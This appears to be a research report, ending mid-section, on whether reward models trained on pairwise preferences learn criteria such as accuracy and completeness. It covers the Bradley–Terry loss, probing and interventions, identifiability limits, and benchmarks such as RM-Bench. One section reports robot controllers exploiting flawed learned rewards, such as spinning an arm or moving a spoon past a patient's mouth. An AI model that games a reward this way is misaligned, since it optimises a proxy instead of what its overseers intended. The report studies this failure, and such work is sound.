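# Do reward models trained on pairwise preferences learn criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and can those criteria be read off?

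## How a reward model is trained, and what it would mean for it to have a criterion

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one answer to it and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Chatbot developers build these models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the usual two-stage procedure, in which developers first train a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers and then adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Some developers simply use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers.

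People who choose one answer over another usually have a reason, such as that it was more accurate, covered more, or was easier to read. The training data include the choice but not the reason. A reward model may still learn to score answers by qualities that people would name, and if it does, people may be able to identify those qualities in the model and write them down. Good predictions of people's choices aren't evidence enough for either conclusion, since the model could make them by other means.

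### From choices to a score

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Each is a pairwise preference, which records which of two answers to the same prompt won, but not why. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected comparisons faster for OpenAI's InstructGPT models by having labellers rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the training data contain a good deal of disagreement.

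Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers a list of six criteria (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style). They told the labellers that criteria near the top generally weigh more, and said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another. The reward model never received these criteria, because it was trained only on the posts, the pairs of summaries and the labellers' choices between them. Labellers could also explain their decisions on the labelling website. The team read some of these explanations when a result was surprising, but left training on them as an idea for later work.

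The reward model itself starts out as a language model, its base model. A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that it recomputes layer by layer, and its last step turns the final list into a prediction of the next word. Developers take that last step off and put a scalar output in its place. In the notation of Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, the score is

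r(x, y) = h · w

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the list of activations in the top layer at the end of the text, and w a list of weights of the same length. Training usually adjusts both w and the layers that produce h.

To learn from pairs, the model needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

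P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A's score minus B's is the log-odds that a person prefers A, so equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The training loss for each pair is −log P(winner preferred to loser), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

Huo and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is a question about the function of mitochondria in a cell. Answer A describes them as the powerhouses of the cell, which generate energy through cellular respiration. Answer B is longer and more technical, but it describes their function as making proteins by translating messenger RNA, which is mainly the job of ribosomes. An open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores A at 1.23 and B at −0.92, a difference of 2.15. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, A's predicted probability of winning is therefore 1/(1 +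 e^−2.15), or about 90%. If the labeller chose A, the loss on this pair is about 0.11. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 2.26, and the pressure on the score difference is roughly nine times as strong, because that pressure is proportional to one minus the chosen answer's predicted probability of winning.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.23 and 99.08 would give the same probability of 0.90 and the same loss, so a score of 1.23 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

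Huo and colleagues note that answer A is more accurate and shorter than B. A also contains a stock phrase from school biology, which will have appeared many times in the training data of any model of written English. The score of 1.23 is compatible with a model that rewards accuracy, brevity, familiar phrasing, or any mixture of these, and the loss on this pair does not favour any of them over the others.

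### Accuracy, completeness and the features that travel with them

A criterion is a quality that people can name and use to judge answers. Accuracy and completeness come up most often here. An answer is accurate if its claims are true or, when the task supplies a source text, faithful to that text. An answer is complete if it includes everything important that the prompt called for.

The people who collect ratings have made these definitions more exact, but not always in the same way. For accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues asked whether the facts in the summary matched the post, and capped the rating at 5 out of 7 if the summary contained anything that was absent from the post or contradicted it. They called completeness "coverage", and a summary that lacked at least one important piece of information rated a 4. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), coverage also requires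 that everything in the summary be important, so padding lowers the rating. The "correctness" label in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers that Huo and colleagues use, combines accuracy and completeness. An answer gets the top mark only if it contains nothing false and lacks no necessary detail, so a result about "correctness" on that data does not separate the two.

Accuracy and coverage can favour different summaries, and a labeller's choice then records only which summary they preferred overall. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from comparisons that split their labellers. In the post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her situation but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is entirely accurate but misses the gist. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. Whichever summary is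 recorded as the winner, a reward model trained on that record learns only that it was preferred, not that the choice set coverage against accuracy or that the vote was four to three.

A surface feature is a property that can accompany quality but isn't part of it. Length is the best-documented example. It goes with completeness because an answer that covers more usually needs more words. Lists and headings also go with completeness because answers that use them often work through several points. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale, the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, while the dataset's own reference summaries scored 5.54. The copied sentences were also about 50% longer, and the team attributed part of their advantage to the higher coverage ratings that longer summaries get. A confident tone, exact figures and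 specialist vocabulary go with accuracy because people who know a subject tend to write that way, although people who are bluffing tend to do so too.

In the mitochondria pair, some of these cues favor the false answer, which is longer and more technical. A reward model that simply rewarded length or jargon would therefore prefer the false answer. But a model that preferred short answers would choose the true one, so this pair can't be used to distinguish a preference for truth from a preference for short answers.

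### Choices, ratings and rubrics

Finding a criterion in a judge (any model that evaluates answers) is a discovery only if its developers didn't build it in. This report concerns reward models trained only on pairwise preferences, which don't name qualities such as accuracy. If something in such a model corresponds to accuracy, it came from training or the base model without explicit instruction.

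Other models learn from a separate rating for each quality. HelpSteer rates every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model trained to predict those ratings has an output called "correctness" because its makers gave it that label, so the only open question is how well it predicts them. Ratings produce a model of this kind only if they are used in its training. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers flag answers for made-up facts and for failure to follow the instruction, but the loss for their reward model uses only the rankings.

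A language model can also judge using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights or scoring rules. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes such a prompt for judging summaries. The prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and a program extracts the label from the model's reply. The definition of coverage is nearly word for word the one that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for human labellers. Anyone can read the criteria in a rubric, but it is uncertain whether the judge follows them.

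### Five claims

"The reward model cares about accuracy" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, a study of 64 models that evaluate text, separate three claims: that one can decode a preference from a judge's activations, that the activations influence its verdict, and that the judge used that information when it decided. With one claim about outward behaviour placed before these and one about wording after them, there are five:

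1. Sensitivity: the score changes when the quality of the answer changes.
2. Decodability: an observer can recover the quality from the model's activations.
3. Influence: changing the activations that carry the quality changes the score.
4. Use: those activations help to produce the score in the model's ordinary judgments.
5. Description: a written sentence states correctly what the model uses.

The claims are ordered by how much each implies about the inside of the model, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, accuracy might be perfectly decodable in a model whose score is not sensitive to it.

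We can test sensitivity by replacing "cellular respiration" with "photosynthesis" in answer A. The sentence keeps its tone and stock phrase and is only one word shorter, but it is now false. If the score drops well below the original 1.23, but stays the same after a harmless change such as replacing "generate" with "produce", then the score is sensitive to this error. The same result across a large set of such edits on many subjects would be evidence that the score is sensitive to accuracy. The edits have to be plausible errors, however. Few texts say that mitochondria carry out photosynthesis, so a model that only tracked which words usually appear together would also give the edited sentence a lower score.

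Correlation is weaker evidence that a reward model has a criterion. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares reward scores with human ratings of news summaries on qualities such as coherence, consistency and relevance, and concludes that reward models learn distinct aspects of quality, depending on the comparisons in their training data. But the summaries differ in many ways at once, and a summary that is good in one respect tends to be good in others, so a correlation between reward and consistency could come from coherence or length.

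Decodability can be tested with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. For the example, a researcher would run a few thousand true and false answers about biology through the reward model, save the list h for each, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the rest, and does better than both a probe trained on shuffled labels and what length and formatting alone would allow, then h carries information about truth. This does not show that the score depends on that information, which may be left over from the biology text the base model was trained on before it was trained on preferences.

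A probe can decode a quality from h along a direction that has no influence on the score. Since r = h · w, the score depends only on the component of h along w. If a probe finds truth along a direction u at right angles to w, adding any amount of u to h leaves the score unchanged, however accurate the probe is. (The same change in an earlier layer could still affect the score, because later layers transform it.) Evidence of influence therefore has to come from an intervention. The researcher runs the false answer B through the model, shifts the activations along the direction that marks true answers, and checks whether its score rises from −0.92 by more than it does after an equal shift in a random direction. Candidate directions can come from probes or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. However,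 these features can be entangled, meaning that each carries several human-named qualities at once. If the direction for truth also carries brevity, the intervention changes both, and the change in score cannot be attributed to accuracy alone.

Influence and decodability are separate in practice too. Across 39 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network an edit to the activations can flip the verdict and how much better a probe matches human labels than the verdict does.

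Use is harder to establish than influence, because an experimenter can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary operation. A component may change the score when pushed this way and still play no part in ordinary scoring. To show use, an experiment would have to account for the actual gap of 2.15 between the scores of the two unedited answers. The experimenter would set the component that carries accuracy to the same average value in both, leave the rest alone, and compute the scores again. If the gap nearly closed, most of it came through accuracy. If it stayed close to 2, something else put answer A ahead, perhaps its brevity. The result would have to recur over many ordinary pairs, and the component would have to be free of the entanglement just described. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and influence for the judges they studied and say that use remains open.

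A description of a reward model's criterion can fit its past choices without stating the rule behind them. If answer A is both more accurate and shorter than answer B, then "prefer the answer whose factual statements are true" and "prefer the shorter answer" both predict the choice of A. To support a claim about the rule, a description has to predict scores on new answers where rival descriptions disagree with it, such as a long true answer about mitochondria and a short false one. It also has to name the same quality that intervening on the model's internals showed to affect its scores. A description could pass the first test and fail the second if length and accuracy happened to coincide in every answer tested.

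## What comparisons can and cannot determine in theory

Labellers' choices narrow down the scores a reward model can learn, but they leave some facts about those scores completely undetermined. The loss alone leaves some of these facts undetermined, however many pairs the labellers compare.

### What the loss leaves free

Since the loss depends only on score differences, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss and the predicted choices unchanged. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt. For example, one could add 5 to every score on biology questions and subtract 3 from every score on requests for poems. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) likewise recovers a score function from the preferences that function produces only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

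So if a reward model gives higher scores to biology answers than to poems, the labellers' choices did not require that gap. It comes from the initial weights and from using one network to score every prompt, so that training on one prompt shifts the scores on others. A researcher looking for a criterion therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt, because a correlation between score and accuracy across many prompts could partly reflect gaps that no labeller judged.

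### When accuracy and length always go together

Suppose a reward model computes its score from just two qualities:

score = a × accuracy + b × length

Suppose also that in every training pair one answer is ahead by one unit of accuracy and one unit of length, and that labellers choose it 88% of the time. The score difference is then a + b, and the model fits the data perfectly whenever a + b = 2, because 1/(1 + e^−2) is 0.88. Now give the model a new pair in which the accurate answer is one unit shorter. The difference becomes a − b, and models that agreed on all the training pairs disagree:

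| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on length (b) | Probability for the favoured answer in a training pair | Probability for the accurate, shorter answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.88 | more than 0.99 |

The last model penalises length, yet it fits the training data as well as the others. A million more pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum a + b but would not show how to divide it between a and b. Either the data must include pairs in which accuracy and length don't vary together, or something other than the data must determine the division.

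Real data are rarely this bad, since some accurate answers are short. Pukdee and colleagues use a measure called connectivity to show how much it matters when few training pairs set accuracy against length. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, for any two score functions, of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test pairs. For a linear model like the one above, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences. If half of the test pairs set accuracy against length but only a share p of the training pairs do, the connectivity is 2p, so it is 0 if no training pairs do, 0.1 if 5% do, and 1 if half do. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the learned score differences that is inversely proportional to the connectivity, so the bound is ten times as loose with 5% of such pairs as with 50%. A few thousand such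 pairs in a large dataset may be enough, but a few dozen probably aren't.

When the data don't settle the division, the training procedure does. Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all the weights that add up to 2, the penalty favours (1, 1), whose squares sum to 2, over (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose squares sum to 4. The model then treats the new pair as a coin flip. If the network happens to represent length on a larger scale, so that the same difference in length counts as two units instead of one, the penalty favours weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.8 on length. The model now gives the accurate, shorter answer only a 23% chance. Nothing about the labellers has changed. (The example also assumes that accuracy and length each have a coordinate of their own, which may not hold inside a real network.)

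### When no set of scores fits the choices

So far some set of weights has matched the labellers' choices exactly. With real labellers there may be no such set. Consider three answers to a medical question:

- Brief is entirely accurate but leaves a lot out.
- Full covers everything and contains one error.
- Sloppy covers nearly everything and contains several errors.

Suppose 60% of labellers judge only by accuracy and rank the answers Brief, Full, Sloppy, from best to worst. The other 40% judge only by completeness and rank them Full, Sloppy, Brief. Every labeller is perfectly consistent. In the pooled data, Brief beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Full always beats Sloppy.

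Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the odds of Brief beating Sloppy must equal the odds of Brief beating Full times the odds of Full beating Sloppy. Here that would require 1.5 to equal 1.5 times infinity, so no three scores can reproduce the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that scores can match the preference probabilities exactly only if each answer can be assigned a number so that the odds for every pair are the ratio of the two answers' numbers.

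They also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees this. If, for a given prompt, the process that produces winning answers is independent of the process that produces losing ones, a Bradley–Terry model fits, and the right score for an answer is

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ is how likely the answer is to turn up as a winner and p₋ how likely it is to turn up as a loser. Accuracy and completeness affect this score only through how often answers win and lose. The guarantee can fail if, for example, someone makes each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then no longer independent.

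When the rule fails, the loss still has a well-defined minimum. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the labellers' preference probabilities and the model's. The average gives more weight to pairs that labellers compare more often. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore arrives at the closest set of probabilities that any scores can produce. If labellers compare the three medical answers equally often, the result is as follows:

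| Comparison | Labellers | Best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brief beats Full | 60% | 42% |
| Brief beats Sloppy | 60% | 78% |
| Full beats Sloppy | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model puts Full above Brief, although most labellers chose Brief in that comparison.

More data does not remove these errors. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry rule. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 where the rule held, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 where it did not.

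Even where the rule holds, the recovery theorem covers only the kinds of pairs that labellers compared, and it recovers only the probability of each choice. In the accuracy-and-length example, all four models in the table fully satisfy the theorem.

### Labellers who use different criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences the labeller's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. In the medical example, the hidden context is the criterion that each labeller uses. It could also be the labeller's income, mood or interpretation of the instructions.

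They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat. Brief wins 60% of the time against each of its rivals, so its count is 0.60. Full wins 40% of the time against Brief and always beats Sloppy, so its count is 0.70. Sloppy's count is 0.20. The fitted scores have the same order, with Full first, Brief second and Sloppy last. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

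Full scores higher than Brief only because the comparisons also included Sloppy. If labellers had compared only Brief with Full, Brief would have scored higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A researcher who saw only the final scores might conclude that the labellers cared more about completeness than accuracy, even though 60% of them cared only about accuracy.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper also covers cases where some answers appear more often than others. In one example, two equally common types of people judge three answers, and raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with infinite data.

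Another of their examples concerns summaries. One type of person strongly favours long summaries (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), another favours short ones just as strongly, and a third mildly favours medium ones (1, against 0 for the others). The medium summary has the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for each of the others) but the highest Borda count, though it is preferred to each of the others in only about 50.3% of comparisons. The learned scores for the three lengths would therefore be nearly equal, and someone inspecting them could easily conclude that length did not affect the choices, although two of the three types care strongly about it.

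Pairwise comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10, for an average gain of 1.2. If the 20% gain only 2, there is an average loss of 0.4. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, with 80% against the information, so no method can use them to determine whether including it helps or harms users on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to a wider class of choice rules, and find that even a little information about labellers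 helps, such as knowing which two choices came from the same person.

The learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. Ordinary carelessness may have roughly this effect. Disagreement over criteria usually doesn't, because it affects some answers much more than others. For example, labellers disagree about Brief but all like an answer that is both complete and accurate.

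Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context can be detected in practice using HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other. They trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and measured how much of the total variation came from differences between answers rather than from the width of those ranges. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for both halves together. The lower share for the combined data is good evidence that the method can detect a mixture of criteria. But the method doesn't identify those criteria, and a single low share would be hard to interpret without results from the separate halves.

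The mixture also affected ordinary single-score models. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained on harmlessness data in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%.

### An experiment with a known true reward

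When humans label the comparisons, the true reward function is unknown, so the learned one can't be checked against it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this problem by using simulated robot tasks in which a formula defines the true reward. In Reacher, for instance, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used.

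The team took a controller that was already good at the task, mixed in random actions to varying degrees, and recorded 324 runs. They paired every run with every other, giving 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better run in each. They trained a small neural network on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and tested it on pairs from new runs. They then trained one controller to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true reward, and scored both controllers on both rewards.

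| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Learned reward earned (controller trained on learned / true reward) | True reward earned (same order) | Success rate (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

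The learned rewards predicted more than 90% of choices correctly, yet in all three tasks they gave a higher score to the controller that performed badly. So the failure came from the learned reward, not the controller's training.

In Reacher the cause was a distractor, an input that has no effect on the true reward. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the recorded runs, and the network learned a small positive weight for it. The weight did little harm on the test pairs because none of the recorded runs included very fast spinning. But a controller that maximised the learned reward spun the arm very fast. Removing the distractors from the input greatly improved performance.

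Removing them did not help in the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input. The spoon nearly always approached the face from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted the choices about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues simulated a labeller who chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry rule and so mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Accuracy on new pairs stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting controllers performed far worse. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels when measured on the recorded runs (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it when measured on the behaviour that the controllers produced (0.164 against 0.130).

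Preference learning did succeed in HalfCheetah, where the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the good controller higher. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, test whether collecting more informative pairs helps, as the accuracy-and-length example suggests it should. In some of their gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stops moving. In the training runs the agent usually stops at the goal, so still water predicts success. Standard preference learning learned to reward the goal with some random seeds and the still water with others. When an algorithm picked the comparisons that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, the average return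 in a task with lava rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is modest, with only five seeds per task. In one of the six tasks, every method did poorly.

These networks are tiny and start from random weights. The experiments show that a network can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still learn a badly wrong reward, but they don't measure how often this happens in reward models built from language models.

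### The reply from pretraining

A reward model for text starts from a base model trained on a large amount of human writing, which may make some explanations of a choice more likely than others before training on comparisons begins. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she liked the small classes or the liberal arts focus, not that she chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry rule by itself contains no such assumption.

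The mathematics gives this reply some support. In the example with the weight penalty, the quality that the network represented on a larger scale received more of the credit. If pretraining makes accuracy more prominent, so that a difference in accuracy counts as two units and a difference in length as one, a model trained with the same penalty gives the accurate, shorter answer a 77% chance of being preferred, instead of 23%. But the same mechanism favours length if the base model represents length most strongly. Which qualities base models represent most strongly is an empirical question.

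Wojtowicz and colleagues show that building in sensible expectations about why people choose as they do can help predict their choices. They had a language model list reasons for choosing between options, condensed these into ten named dimensions, and located each dimension in the output of an unmodified text-embedding model. They then predicted people's choices using only those ten dimensions. Accuracy on held-out choices was higher than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

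The gain is large given that each participant made only 20 choices in the main task. But for films, the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most did about as well, so the benefit there may come from discarding unimportant variation rather than from having the right reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues also imposed the named dimensions on the model. They point out that language models can give reasonable explanations of a choice in words, but ordinary training on choices need not use those explanations. Their result therefore does not show that a reward model would rely only on sensible reasons without such a constraint.

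A sensible expectation about what labellers value can also be wrong for a particular group. Some labellers choose the longer answer because it is longer. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one in their comparisons, a reward model that starts out favouring accuracy will learn accuracy as their criterion, and no number of further comparisons of that kind will correct the error.

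## Experiments that change one quality of an answer at a time

An experimenter can edit an answer so that one quality changes and the rest stay the same, then score both versions with the same reward model and prompt. This directly tests how sensitive the score is to that quality, and it can separate accuracy from length even if the two always go together in the training pairs. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

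The experimenter can measure the change in score or check whether the preference flips. Suppose answer A scores 2.0, its rival B scores 0.5, and a version of A with a wrong date scores 1.1. The error lowers the score by 0.9, but A still wins. If A had started at 1.2, the same drop would have left it at 0.3 and flipped the preference. Whether a preference flips depends on how close the two scores were as well as on the effect of the edit, so flip rates from different datasets are hard to compare.

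### Contrastive explanations

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) turned this design into a general method in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They start from a pair of answers that the reward model has ranked. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then rewrites each answer 15 times, changing one of these attributes each time: avoidance of the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the answer touches on private information) and verbosity.

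Correctness here means factual correctness. The list doesn't include completeness. The closest qualities are informativeness, helpfulness (whether the answer addresses the points in the question) and verbosity (the amount of relevant detail combined with whether the answer is too long).

GPT-4o first lists the words in an answer that bear on each attribute. It then uses this list to rewrite the answer, making it worse on one attribute if it originally scored higher than the other answer in the pair, and better if it scored lower. The reward model scores the new version against the unchanged other answer. The rewrite is called a counterfactual if it reverses which answer scores higher, and a semifactual if it doesn't. The share of pairs that reverse for an attribute measures how sensitive the reward model is to it.

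Jiang and colleagues applied this to three small open reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters (v1 and v2) and one with 1.4 billion. Only v2's training data included a dataset about harmless answers, which gave them one good way to check the method. The method did detect this difference. When GPT-4o made the preferred answers from that dataset worse on one of 15 attributes at a time, v2's preference flipped most often for harmlessness, avoidance, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other.

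The attributes that mattered most when GPT-4o made the winning answer worse were often different from those that mattered most when it made the losing answer better. The correlation between the two rankings of attributes was between 0.03 and 0.49, depending on the model and dataset, so the experiment did not produce one stable list of criteria for each model.

This is early work on models much smaller than later ones, and some of its findings are weaker in larger models. In one example, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and v2 gave a safe answer a higher score after a rewrite added disrespectful language. Jiang and colleagues followed this up with 110 answers into which GPT-4o had inserted "the hell", as in "What the hell do you mean?" The three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of cases. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%.

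In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used attribute rewriting to look for failures in a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They defined a failure as a rewrite that still clearly belongs to its original class (for instance, a harmless answer that is still harmless) but that the reward model now ranks on the wrong side of the other answer in the pair. Attribute rewriting found such failures among rejected answers but largely missed them among preferred ones.

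Pathmanathan and Huang's own method has a language model write an answer word by word, using the reward model's score to steer the choice of words towards good answers that score badly or bad answers that score well. It found failures of both kinds. A low flip rate under attribute rewriting is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is robust, since the rewrites may not have included the edits that would have made the model fail.

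### Accuracy

The largest test of accuracy uses whole answers instead of edited pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives reward models one accurate and three inaccurate answers to each of 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. A model is correct on a question only if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

Some of the inaccurate answers were ordinary answers that happened to contain errors, and others came from language models that the team had instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

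Malik and colleagues also trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. The best, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 81.3% on the factuality questions, and the best built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained elsewhere, scored 84.6%. Among language models that give their judgments in words, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%. These 2025 results show that models trained only on preferences can do about as well at this task as large general-purpose models of that year.

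It's less clear how much of this is sensitivity to truth. The four answers differ in more than accuracy, so a reward model might instead be recognising the style of a stronger language model. Malik and colleagues checked this by drawing all four answers from the same language model, and the test was not clearly easier or harder.

Reward models trained on Tulu, a set of 270,000 preferences, did better on factuality than models trained on a smaller set called Skywork (74.3% against 62.9% on one base model, with similar gaps on others). GPT-4o supplied the Tulu preferences and also labelled the test answers, so some of the gap may reflect agreement with GPT-4o rather than accuracy, although the second check by Claude should limit this.

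The most important result for editing experiments comes from comparing errors that a language model made on instruction with ordinary errors, which it made without being told to. The test was hardest when all the inaccurate answers contained ordinary errors, and Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at detecting the instructed ones. One of their published examples shows a possible reason. An inaccurate answer about how test cricket differs from one-day cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. No such rule exists, and the phrase is odd enough to give the answer away. An ordinary error is one to which a language model gave a high probability, and a reward model built from a similar language model may also treat it as likely.

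If this explanation is right, experiments that insert errors into answers overstate how sensitive reward models are to accuracy. Ordinary errors are a fairer test, but the answers that contain them also differ in other ways.

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, deals with style more directly. It has right and wrong answers to the same prompt, each in several styles, from short plain text to long text with headings and lists. On Normal pairs both answers have the same style. On Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, and on Hard pairs the wrong answer does. Guessing earns 50%. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report these scores for three published reward models and two that they trained in the ordinary way on the Qwen3 language models:

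| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |

The three columns match the earlier example in which a score is a × accuracy + b × length. Easy pairs test a + b, Normal pairs test a alone, and Hard pairs test a − b. All five models score well above 50% on Normal pairs, so they respond to content when style gives no help. On Hard pairs they score close to 50% or lower, with Qwen3-4B below chance, so style outweighs content in roughly half of those pairs or more.

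"Content" covers more than accuracy here, because RM-Bench also includes safety questions, where the right answer may be a refusal. The five models scored between 80.5% and 95.7% on safety, but only 54.7% to 69.8% on mathematics and 53.2% to 62.6% on code. The models are therefore much less reliable than their averages suggest when an answer is wrong because it contains a mistake.

### Completeness

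There is less evidence on completeness, and much of it comes from models that are not trained on pairwise preferences. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied models that score solutions to mathematics problems. These models are trained on labels that mark whole solutions, or single steps, as correct or incorrect. An outcome model scores the whole solution. A process model scores every step, and Xu and colleagues used its score for the last one.

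Researchers removed parts of a reward model's input and measured how much its score changed. Removing the question generally changed the score least, and removing every solution step except the final answer changed it most. They also kept the solution and altered the question, either swapping in one from another problem or replacing its numbers with random ones. Both alterations changed the score more than removing the question did.

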